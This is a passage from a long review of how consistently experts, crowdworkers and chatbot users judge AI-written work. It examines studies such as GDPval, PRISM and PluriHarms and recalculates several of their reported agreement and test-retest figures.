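*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and other companies on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals based the tasks on their own work, and each task came with a human expert's finished version, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. For 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared this version with a model's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

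The researchers gave each verdict a score of 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. If two experts' scores for the same piece of work are H₁ and H₂, then:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

The researchers scored each pair of verdicts as 1 if they were identical, 0.5 if one was a tie and the other a preference, and 0 if they were opposite. They averaged these scores over every pair of experts who had judged the same piece of work, and then over all the pieces. Average agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between the experts and an automated grader built on GPT-5.

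The professionals' 70.8% agreement includes half credit for ties, so it is higher than a count of exact matches would be. With the same half credit, agreement rises from 63% to 75% for the MT-Bench experts judging first answers, and from 59% to 70% for the students who relabeled Anthropic's data. The professionals therefore agreed about as often as students with an hour of training, though the students compared much shorter texts.

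Patwardhan and colleagues did not correct for chance. They considered kappa and alpha less suitable because the three verdicts have an order, but weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can handle ordered verdicts. On this measure, two experts who choose at random at the same rates agree at least 50% of the time, so chance-corrected agreement is at most (0.708 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.42. With the same 50% chance rate, the automated grader's figure is 0.31. The grader's raw agreement is five percentage points lower than the experts', a gap of about a quarter of the experts' agreement above chance.

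Agreement was highest for the weakest models, where chance also matters most. The researchers explain that experts could more easily tell these models' work from a human's, but lopsided verdicts would raise agreement even by chance. GPT-4o's work beat the human version only 12.5% of the time. If two experts picked winners at random at that rate, with no ties, they would agree 78% of the time. At GPT-5's win rate of 39%, they would agree 52% of the time.

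The experts could also sometimes guess which version came from a model. Claude's work often used the first person, for example, and Grok's occasionally mentioned Grok by name. Experts with similar attitudes to AI could then prefer the same version for reasons unrelated to quality.

In a follow-up, the researchers took work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version and asked other experts how serious the failure was. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert considered GPT-5's work better than the human's. The true rate of reversals may be higher, because the new experts could tell that a colleague had preferred the human version and may have deferred to that judgment.

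### Three readers for every research report

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected preference judgments on long reports that AI systems had written after searching the web. They recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree, and three of them judged each pair of reports. The experts did not necessarily specialize in a report's subject, but they could skip pairs outside their expertise. In the guidelines, the researchers told them to read both reports in full before comparing them and suggested spending 10 to 15 minutes per pair. The experts could not declare a tie.

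Across 5,651 pairs of reports, two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428 (95% confidence interval 0.412 to 0.444). All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected if each had chosen at random. Agreement varied by topic. The last column below assumes chance agreement of 50%, which is reasonable because the researchers randomized the order of the reports.

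| Topic | Kappa | Implied agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |

Lv and colleagues attribute the spread to how easily readers can verify a report's claims. That is plausible, but the law reports may also have differed more in quality. Even in law, two experts disagreed on about a quarter of pairs.

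The researchers made the task harder by keeping only the two best reports for each question, but their quality checks probably raised agreement. Before starting, each expert had to match the researchers' own choices on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. The researchers later hid more of these pairs in every batch, retrained experts who fell below 80%, and reviewed batches with a kappa below 0.4. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect the researchers' standards, as with OpenAI's summary labelers.

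Three forced choices per pair cannot show whether the disagreement came from a few divisive pairs or was spread evenly. If a share p of all experts would choose Report 1, two experts agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), and three are unanimous with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p). Both rates depend only on the average of p(1 − p), so the unanimity rate adds no information about how p varies between pairs. Agreement of 71.4% could mean that in every pair, 83% of experts favor the same report, or that all experts agree on 43% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound for models trained on these judgments and attribute most of their own model's remaining errors to ambiguous pairs. A fourth judgment per pair would help to test this explanation.

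### Which argument is more persuasive

Agreement can be much lower when the question invites a personal reaction. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, asked 288 crowdworkers to choose the more persuasive of two arguments for banning single-use plastics. Two raters agreed only 56.0% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.118). The same model wrote all the arguments, and all of them favored the ban, so the two being compared may have differed little. No experts took part, so the study cannot show whether expertise would have raised agreement.

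Agreement of 56% does not mean that people had no shared preference. If every pair divided people in the same proportion, 56% agreement would correspond to a split of about 67% to 33%, or two to one. Each participant judged 10 pairs from a pool of 50, so each pair received about 58 judgments on average. If alpha is treated as the reliability of a single judgment, the reliability of an average of 58 is:

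(58 × 0.118) / (1 + 57 × 0.118) = 0.89

A second group of similar people would therefore probably favor the same argument in most pairs, even though one person's choice does not predict another's well.

### Physicians grading health answers

Physicians judging medical answers have relevant expertise and a more factual question to answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether five models had answered clinical questions correctly. On a core set of 200 questions, pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.612. The same physicians agreed much less about how difficult the questions were, with an alpha of 0.208.

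*JHealthBench-L* (2026) is a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, which scores a model's answers to health questions by checking them against written criteria. Two physicians judged the same 911 items, and their balanced F1 was 0.756. This is the average of their specific agreement on "met" and "not met", and it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.51 if both physicians marked about the same number of items as met. On the cases that overlap with the original HealthBench data, the original physicians' balanced F1 was 0.728, or a kappa of about 0.46.

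The two physicians' total scores for a case differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks, even though many of these disagreements could have canceled out across the case's 12 or so items. One physician may have been stricter throughout a case, or a few items may have been worth most of the points.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines the sources of such disagreements. Differences between individual physicians and between specialties were small, and most of the variation was specific to the case. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when more information could have resolved the uncertainty, but hardly changed (1.01 times as high) when the medical question was ambiguous in a way that more information could not resolve. This suggests that fuller case descriptions would prevent some disagreements, but probably not many, since this kind of uncertainty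 explained only about 3% of the variation. Some of the unexplained variation may come from physicians judging the same case differently at different times, which only repeat judgments could reveal.

### Nearly perfect agreement on factual checks

Experts agreed almost perfectly in a Google DeepMind test. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, gave AI models professional tasks that required reading drawings, charts, scans and other files. For each task, an expert wrote pass-or-fail criteria, about 71 on average, and weighted each from 1 to 5. Three other experts then checked one model's work on each of 50 tasks. Two experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.996.

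Singh and colleagues expected this result because the criteria specify what the expert should find, such as a calculated value within a set margin of the correct one. For this study, they also kept only criteria with weights of 3 to 5, to focus on factual, quantitative and structural requirements. The experts therefore mostly had to compare the work with a stated answer. Their high agreement shows that the criteria were clear, but it doesn't show that they would have agreed on the work's overall quality.

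Splitting a judgment into criteria does not by itself produce such high agreement, since the physicians also used explicit criteria and their kappas were only about 0.5. Their criteria probably required more interpretation, such as deciding whether an answer explained a risk clearly enough. Agreement approaches 100% when the person who writes a criterion has already settled such questions.

### What criteria leave undecided

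Experts can agree on how well two pieces of work meet each criterion and still disagree about which is better. For example, two experts could give two legal reports the same verdict on every criterion but prefer different reports because they weight the criteria differently.

| Criterion | Report 1 | Report 2 | First expert's weight | Second expert's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the right law | Pass | Fail | 3 | 1 |
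| Answers every part of the question | Fail | Pass | 1 | 1 |
| Has a clear summary | Fail | Pass | 1 | 1 |

The first expert scores Report 1 higher, by 3 points to 2. The second scores Report 2 higher, by 2 points to 1. They agree on every criterion but prefer different reports because they weight the criteria differently. Google DeepMind fixed the weights before the three experts began, so this kind of disagreement could not appear in its test.

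The choice of criteria also varies between experts. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), three trained graders judged models' answers to questions about business-school cases. For ten shared answers, each grader wrote a checklist before seeing the answer and then used it to assign a score. The checklists had 10.7 items on average, and two graders' checklists for the same question differed in length by 3.6 items on average, even though both had the same instructor's solution. The graders also often gave the same answer different scores. The difference in length is only a rough measure of how much the criteria differed, because one grader may split a requirement that another states as a single item, and lists of equal length can cover different things.

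A fixed set of general criteria may miss what matters in a particular comparison. Lv and colleagues had a language model score the research reports using general criteria written by people. The experts preferred the higher-scoring report in only 48.8% of test pairs, no better than chance. When another model, trained on the experts' choices, wrote new criteria for each question, this rose to as much as 65.7%. The general criteria may have failed because both reports in each pair already met them fairly well, though the language model's scoring mistakes could also have contributed.

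Experts may not be able to state all of their own criteria. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts scored AI-written business proposals and later described how they had scored them. The researchers then adjusted a language model to imitate each expert. Adding an expert's stated criteria to a description of the expert's background lowered the model's accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for only one. The researchers infer that expert judgment depends partly on tacit knowledge, which experts cannot easily put into words.

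This is weak evidence about the experts, because the model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that may have used the descriptions poorly. Its scores for innovativeness matched the experts' only 4.1% of the time on average, which is worse than random guessing on a ten-point scale. Unpredictable scoring by the experts would not alone explain such a low rate, so the model probably scored consistently too high or too low.

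Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to rescore some proposals about three months later. Of these scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. The researchers do not state how many scores they collected, and the percentages are consistent with as few as eight. If larger samples gave similar results, some of the disagreement between experts would come from individual experts scoring inconsistently.

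## PRISM and PluriHarms, where one person rates the same or similar content again

Few studies ask raters to judge the same thing twice, so Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two existing datasets for cases where one person had happened to score the same or nearly the same content more than once. The scores often differed widely. They argue that some ratings express no preference. If so, part of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 that Zhang and colleagues attributed to taste may have come from raters who had no preference.

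### Two rating tasks

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, and 1,396 of them held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. After their first message, participants saw up to four answers from different models side by side and rated each one by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The website recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not display the number. The model with the highest score then gave two answers to each later message, generated with some randomness so that they usually differed.

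Researchers still use PRISM to study how models could adapt to individual users, as in *PRISM-X* (2026), so it matters whether each person's scores are stable.

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States scored 150 chatbot requests from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They saw no answers, and judged how harmful it would be if an assistant gave a helpful and accurate response. These scores are therefore not preference judgments, although they raise the same question of whether people score consistently. Each rater judged all 150 requests in random order in a single session.

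A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 starting prompts, with the versions ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. Li and colleagues then selected 150 of these requests, most of them borderline, with at most two versions of any starting prompt.

### What the search found

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar two prompts were, with 1 meaning identical. They set the minimum similarity at 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same request twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

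| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs scored by one person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Mean gap across all pairs | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

In 44 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, the response and the model were identical. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

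The PluriHarms comparisons come from seven pairs of similar requests, three of which the researchers considered equivalent in meaning. On those three, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for ways to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

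### Scores without a preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues base their interpretation on survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they gave to the same questions at another time. He concluded that many respondents had no stable opinion. Later researchers suggested that people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are called non-attitudes.

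Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations stand out at the time. In earlier experiments, people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option a higher numerical value. People also respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent.

From this research, Ghafouri and colleagues derive four types of response:

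| Type | What produces the score | How it would show up in the data | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but must answer | Large changes on repeats, even where there is little to have a view about | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgment on the spot | Scores that change with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
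| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or does not read carefully | Scores that make no sense, such as a high score for a failed answer | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, which may be weak | Similar scores over time and across wordings | Use for training |

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 identical repeats as non-attitudes, including the greeting, and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those 14, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54. The researchers suggest that the answer seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. They classified four repeats as measurement artifacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for an answer that repeated the prompt, and only one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

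Repeat ratings cannot be used to detect differences in how raters interpret a word such as "helpful" if each rater interprets it consistently, so the researchers recommend interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

### What the 44 cases can show

The search kept only repeats with a gap of at least 15 points, so the 44 cases cannot show how common each type of response is, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Excluding the smaller gaps also inflates the mean gap of 35 points. To calculate a test-retest rate, readers would need the number of identical repeats with smaller gaps, which the paper does not give.

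The classification also depends heavily on the content. The researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about each exchange, and if they thought not, they usually classified the case as a non-attitude. They cite as evidence for their categories that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, but this result largely follows from how they classified the cases.

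The greeting ratings could also reflect a constructed preference, where the rater changes the standard between ratings. A rater might give the greeting 100 once because it is exactly what "Hello" calls for, and 50 another time because it is neither good nor bad. The researchers note that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

### Identical answers on one screen

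Some of the "repeats" may be identical replies rated on the same screen rather than on two occasions. After the first message, both answers on a PRISM screen came from the same model, which could easily produce the same short reply twice. In one of the 44 cases, the prompt was "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", and the reply mentioned tips on investing money. A participant is unlikely to have had this exact exchange in two separate conversations.

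That person scored the two identical replies 100 and 50. Kirk and colleagues found an unusual number of scores at exactly 50, which they attribute to participants not moving the slider. Someone who saw the same text twice might have scored one copy and ignored the other. Four of the nine PRISM cases that Ghafouri and colleagues describe include a score of exactly 50.

The greeting is stronger evidence of a real change. The person gave it three scores, and a later screen showed only two answers, so they must have seen it on at least two screens.

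The search required the same prompt, response and model, but not the same neighboring answers or earlier conversation, so these may have differed. PRISM asked participants to rate the responses using their own judgment and did not ask them to compare. But the scores on the first screen decided which model would continue, so participants had a reason to separate the answers. The same greeting might get 100 next to a clumsy reply and 50 next to a better one.

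Some variation is also normal on a slider without numbers. Suppose a person's scores are normally distributed around a fixed opinion, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points. About 20% of repeats would then differ by at least 15 points, which matches the rate for the 683 PRISM pairs. These larger gaps would average only about 21 points, so imprecise use of the slider cannot explain the average of 35 in the identical repeats, though unmoved sliders might explain part of it.

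### Figures that don't fit together

The PRISM figures in the results table are hard to reconcile. If 136 of the 683 pairs differ by at least 15 points, the other 547 differ by at most 14. Even if all 547 differed by 14, the 136 would need an average gap of about 63 points to produce the overall mean of 23.7. The 44 identical repeats average 35, so the remaining 92 would need to average about 76.

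The table probably combines the inconsistency rate from the small sample with the mean gap and median from a larger one reported in an appendix. The larger sample comes from a wider search at the same similarity threshold, which found 43,933 PRISM pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. That rate is close to the median rater's 56.4%, and a mean gap of 23.7 would be unsurprising in such a sample.

Most pairs in the large sample cannot be repeats. PRISM participants sent 27,172 messages with 26,673 different wordings, so at most 499 messages repeated an earlier one. But the wider search returned 26,582 pairs with a prompt similarity of 1.00, so almost all of these must be two answers to a single message. An opening screen with four answers contains six such pairs, so 8,011 conversations could supply up to 48,066 of them.

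The task asks participants to say which answers are better, so giving two different answers different scores is not inconsistent. The claim that a typical PRISM participant contradicted themselves on more than half of similar pairs therefore has little support. The smaller sample has a milder version of the same problem, since 70 of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent had identical prompts but different responses.

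The PluriHarms total of 240 also includes reasonable judgments. In four of the seven pairs, the researchers considered one request more harmful than the other. For example, one request asks how a school records grades, while the other asks what personal details it keeps about its students. In 106 of the 240 comparisons, the rater scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, which the researchers later classify as consistent. Excluding these leaves 134 of the 673 comparisons, or 19.9%. The paper also gives a stricter count of 78 inconsistencies, or 11.6%. This includes only gaps above 30 points between equivalent requests and, in the other four pairs, gaps above 15 points where the rater scored the less harmful request higher.

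### Whether the equivalent requests are equivalent

The 16.7% figure is better evidence of inconsistency because it covers only the three pairs that one researcher judged equivalent. The paper recommends independent checks of these judgments.

| Pair | Average scores | Gaps above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
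| Manipulating a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The average scores for the two reactor requests differ by 15 points because raters tended to see the first as more harmful. Random inconsistency in individual ratings would have mostly canceled out in the averages. Raters may have judged the first request more harshly because it describes ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximizing power output, which could sound like a normal engineering goal. It is debatable whether this is a superficial framing effect or a real difference in meaning.

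The two app requests are not clearly equivalent either. One asks how a researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", and the other says the user is studying security testing. The researchers treated such differences as irrelevant here, though in another pair they expected a stated protective purpose to lower the harm score. The average scores are nearly identical, so raters did not share a view that one request is worse. The large individual gaps could come from unstable judgments or from stable but opposite readings of the wording.

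### Strict raters and flipped labels

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistency biases the overall results. They report that PluriHarms raters who were more inconsistent tended to give lower harm scores (a correlation of −0.65), and that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority label for 18.6% of requests.

This analysis uses a different measure of inconsistency. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme:

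inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores

A low ratio counts as consistent. But this measure compares different requests, and Li and colleagues deliberately included requests with different levels of harm, so a careful rater should give them different scores.

Strict raters can also appear more consistent than lenient ones. Under the 15-point rule, someone who scores every request between 90 and 100 never counts as inconsistent. The ratio corrects for raters who use only a narrow part of the scale, but it can still make strict raters look more consistent. Suppose two raters score every request either 0 or 100, would repeat every score exactly, and are judging a theme whose requests are more harmful than average.

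| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all requests scored 100 | 80% | 20% |
| Share of requests in the theme scored 100 | 95% | 40% |
| Variance across all requests | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Variance within the theme | 475 | 2,400 |
| Inconsistency ratio | 0.30 | 1.50 |

The strict rater seems very consistent and the lenient rater seems worse than random, even though neither changes their mind. This could explain some of the −0.65 correlation, particularly if the requests assigned to harm themes were more harmful than the rest.

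The ratio also varied much more between themes than between raters. In the researchers' model, themes accounted for about half of the random variation and raters for about 11%. Raters' demographic and psychological traits did not usefully predict the ratio, and the researchers concluded that inconsistency is not limited to a few bad raters. But the ratio may mainly reflect how varied the requests in each theme are.

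The reported effects of filtering are also too large. To estimate them, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and checked whether a majority scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The reported 18.6% seems to add these results, since 28 / 150 is 18.7%. Removing the less consistent half changed only 17 labels, or 11.3%.

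Similarly, according to the abstract, filtering shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but 13.19 points is the difference between the means of the two halves. Removing the lower-scoring half would raise the overall mean by only about half that, 6.6 points.

Any filter that favored strict raters would change some labels, because nearly two thirds of the requests came from the middle three of the 11 harm levels. The paper does not report a comparison with removing half the raters at random, or show whether filtering would improve a reward model.

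### Inattention and richer noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that raters were not paying attention, because inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and judged clear cases well. This argument is fair for PluriHarms, where Li and colleagues excluded the eight people who failed any of three checks. The remaining 100 gave obviously harmful requests an average score of 92 and obviously harmless ones an average of 7.

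Both questions in the Goldman Sachs pair are harmless, so a gap above 30 points probably reflects a lapse or a misunderstanding. Such gaps occurred in 5% of comparisons, against 22% to 24% for the other two pairs, so occasional lapses are unlikely to explain most of the large gaps on the harder requests. The case against such errors is weaker for PRISM, where the data cannot rule out unmoved sliders and duplicate answers on one screen.

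Another objection is that developers can handle inconsistency with better statistical models that estimate how reliable each rater is or how much scores vary on each item. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some variation is informative. If someone chooses one answer in 75% of contexts, for example, developers can treat that as a weak preference. But they argue that a single noise model cannot distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a response that depends on wording. They also cite the link between inconsistency and lower harm scores, but this is weak support because of the problems with their ratio.

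Their argument is strongest for wording effects, which, like biased votes on a leaderboard, do not cancel out. A model that assumes independent errors will therefore treat them as real differences. Random answers are easier to handle, because a model can learn to give less weight to people with no preference.

PluriHarms also contains evidence that raters were not answering purely at random. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a rater's scores for 100 requests and asked it to predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it saw the group's average scores instead. Each person's scores therefore reflected something stable about that person, though perhaps little more than how strict they were.

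Ghafouri and colleagues also respond to the concern that repeat ratings cost too much. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but this gives only a rough estimate for each person. If a rater's true self-agreement rate is 80%, 20 repeats leave a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Pooling 500 repeats across all raters would reduce the margin to about 4 points, so even a small budget could give a useful test-retest rate for a whole dataset.

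## Users choosing again between the same two answers three days later

The accidental repeats in PRISM leave it unclear what each rater saw and when. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small deliberate test in which chatbot users chose between the same two answers again after three days. These users had asked the questions themselves, so they didn't have to guess what someone else wanted.

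The main study examined whether people like answers that draw on what a chatbot remembers about them. Participants supplied a personal profile, a list of recent events and recent queries from their ChatGPT accounts. For each query, one model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) wrote two answers, one with access to nine of these personal details and one without. Participants saw the answers side by side and compared them on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

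One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. The answer with memory scheduled the main session for noon because the profile listed noon as the participant's most productive time. The answer without memory gave a more detailed plan with no fixed hours, and the participant found it much better.

Ten of the participants came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The researchers counted a match if the person preferred the same answer both times, even if the strength of the preference had changed. The intervals in the last column treat all the judgments as independent.

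| First judgment | Same answer preferred again | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

If all the pairs were equally hard, 68% agreement would mean that people pick their usual favorite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The experts on SciArena repeated their own choices 94% of the time after at least two weeks. Their choices may have been easier, because in the three-day study the same model wrote both answers.

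### What 75 repeats can show

The 75 judgments come from only ten people, an average of 7.5 each. If some people are much more consistent than others, the sample contains less information than 75 independent judgments would. For example, if stable differences between people account for a tenth of the variation in whether a repeat matches, the effective sample size is 75 / (1 + 6.5 × 0.1) ≈ 45, and the interval widens to roughly 53% to 80%.

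The true correction may be smaller. In the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, the 16 crowdworkers' self-agreement rates ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. With 200 items each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points.

Strong preferences were 15 points more stable than slight ones, but the 95% interval runs from 7 points in favor of slight preferences to 37 points in favor of strong ones. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five. It is plausible that strong preferences are more stable, but these data provide only a weak test. A study would need about 150 repeats each of strong and slight preferences to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

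The researchers nevertheless trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs with a clear preference, because they considered slight preferences too inconsistent. If those 291 are all of the "much better" judgments, slight preferences made up 57% of the non-tied judgments in the main data but 39% of the repeats. Reweighting the agreement rates for clear and slight preferences to match the main data lowers overall test-retest agreement from 68% to 65%.

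### Ties on the second occasion

In all 75 repeated comparisons, the participant had originally preferred one answer. Participants declared ties in 18% of the main data, so the researchers probably repeated only pairs with an initial preference. Participants could still answer "about the same" the second time, and the researchers don't say how they counted such answers. They define agreement as preferring the same answer in both sessions, so a tie should count as a mismatch. This reading fits their total of 1,047 judgments (972 originals and 75 repeats), which suggests that they didn't drop any repeats.

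If 13 of the 75 repeats were ties, which is close to the rate in the main data, then only 11 of the 24 mismatches were reversals. Excluding the ties, agreement would be 51 of 62, or 82%, rather than 68%. Ties could also explain part of the gap between strong and slight preferences, because moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" takes only a small change of mind.

The selection of pairs also limits how far the rate generalizes. For each participant, a language model examined 100 pairs, and the researchers kept the 15 whose answers differed most because of memory. Large differences should make a choice easier to repeat. But the choice could also be harder to repeat, because the researchers told participants that the answers differed in how they used memory, and people may be unsure whether they want a chatbot to mention their habits. The result may not apply to pairs in which one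 answer is wrong.

### A conversation judged again weeks later

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) incidentally includes another repeat, in a test of how well people can predict each other's preferences. Eleven participants had held 200 conversations with chatbots about topics such as money, family and politics. At each turn, they compared three replies: the chatbot's original, a new one based on what they had said they wanted, and one they had written themselves. Three people then tried to predict these judgments for seven of the conversations. One of the three had been a participant in one of those seven conversations.

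Weeks after the conversation, this person matched 60.0% of their own pairwise choices and 80.5% of their yes-or-no answers about what they wanted from a reply. For the other six conversations, they correctly predicted 63.6% of the participants' pairwise choices and 73.4% of the participants' yes-or-no answers. Their rating of how clearly they had expressed their emotions stayed the same, but their rating of how well the chatbot had met their needs changed.

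This is very little evidence. If the conversation had the minimum of five turns, it contained only 15 pairs of replies, and a rate of 60% would have a 95% interval of 36% to 80%. The person also had to predict their earlier answers rather than judge the replies again, so someone who had changed their mind but remembered the original choice would give the original choice.

A measure of consistency also depends on what counts as a match. In the similarity ratings collected by Qiu and colleagues, every repeat score was within one point of the original. But raters gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 repeats (67%) for overall similarity, 18 (75%) for form and 19 (79%) for meaning.

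### The same labels two weeks apart

The two-week experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues is a larger comparison, though not of preference judgments. Each task had 50 items, and 16 of the 30 crowdworkers who started finished both rounds. The last column below shows disagreement with oneself divided by disagreement with another person, the same ratio used for the translation rankings.

| Task | Same person | Two people | Within-person share of disagreement |
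|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% | 81% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% | 66% |
| Does the expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% | 82% |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% | 77% |

Every crowdworker judged every item on both occasions, so the rates of disagreement with oneself and with others come from the same items and people, unlike in the translation rankings. Crowdworkers disagreed with their own earlier choices about three quarters as often as they disagreed with each other. This ratio might be lower for ordinary items, since the items in this study had already divided other raters.

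Crowdworkers were least consistent about sentiment and most consistent about whether an expression refers to something. The researchers had instead expected people to be more consistent on the first two tasks, where they may have firm opinions, than on the two linguistic ones.

Their review of published papers also shows why so little evidence of this kind exists for language models. More than half of the 56 papers that reported same-rater agreement were about machine translation. Fifteen did not give enough information to work out the delay between the two judgments. Authors who explained why they had collected repeat judgments usually mentioned quality control, and none suggested that a rater's inconsistency could itself be informative.

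### When inconsistency has a pattern

*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) followed one expert over a longer period. The expert divided English translations of three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "contact", "exchange" or "return". They did this three times for each myth, with five weeks to ten months between attempts.

| Myth | Segment boundaries, kappa | Labels, kappa |
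|---|---|---|
| Inanna and Enki | 0.731 | 0.291 |
| Inanna's Descent | 0.655 | 0.203 |
| Gudea Cylinders | 0.465 | 0.168 |

The expert mostly divided the texts in the same places but often chose different labels. The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain the different choices.

In two of the myths, the expert's changes tended to keep the labels in much the same order but start each one a step earlier or later. In Inanna's Descent, this happened 30 times, compared with 12 expected by chance. Shvets noticed the pattern before designing the test for it, and the study has only one human reader, so the pattern needs to be confirmed with others. The study does show that test-retest agreement can be low even when someone's reading of a text is fairly stable. Chatbot users might likewise notice the same strengths and weaknesses each time but weigh them differently.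 Researchers could check this by asking users for their reasons both times.

### Film ratings

Researchers who build recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have asked people to rate the same items repeatedly. In *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017), users rated film trailers several times. Only 35% rated consistently, while about 50% used two different ratings and 15% used three or more. *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017) describes a similar experiment with more variation, in which 27% of users were consistent and 49% gave three or more different responses.

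These percentages are shares of people, while the 68% for chatbot users is a share of repeats, so they can't be compared directly. A single slip makes someone count as inconsistent, so a person who gives their usual rating 95% of the time would appear fully consistent across 25 ratings only 28% of the time. Occasional slips are a less convincing explanation for the 49% who gave at least three different responses.

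*Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* studies rating noise among users of a commercial film site. The "magic barrier" is the lowest error any recommendation algorithm could reach, given that users rate inconsistently. Researchers can estimate it from repeat ratings. If the differences between first and second ratings have a standard deviation of one star, and the errors on the two occasions are independent, a single rating typically differs from the user's own average by about 0.7 stars (1/√2).

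Some methods also use repeat ratings to correct the data. *Understand your Users* (2025) describes algorithms that have users re-rate certain items, but notes that recommender researchers have not yet given this kind of noise their full attention. Film ratings are only a rough guide to chatbot preferences, because a trailer takes little effort to judge, whereas a rater comparing two long answers may miss a mistake on one occasion and notice it on the other.

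### How to design a repeat test

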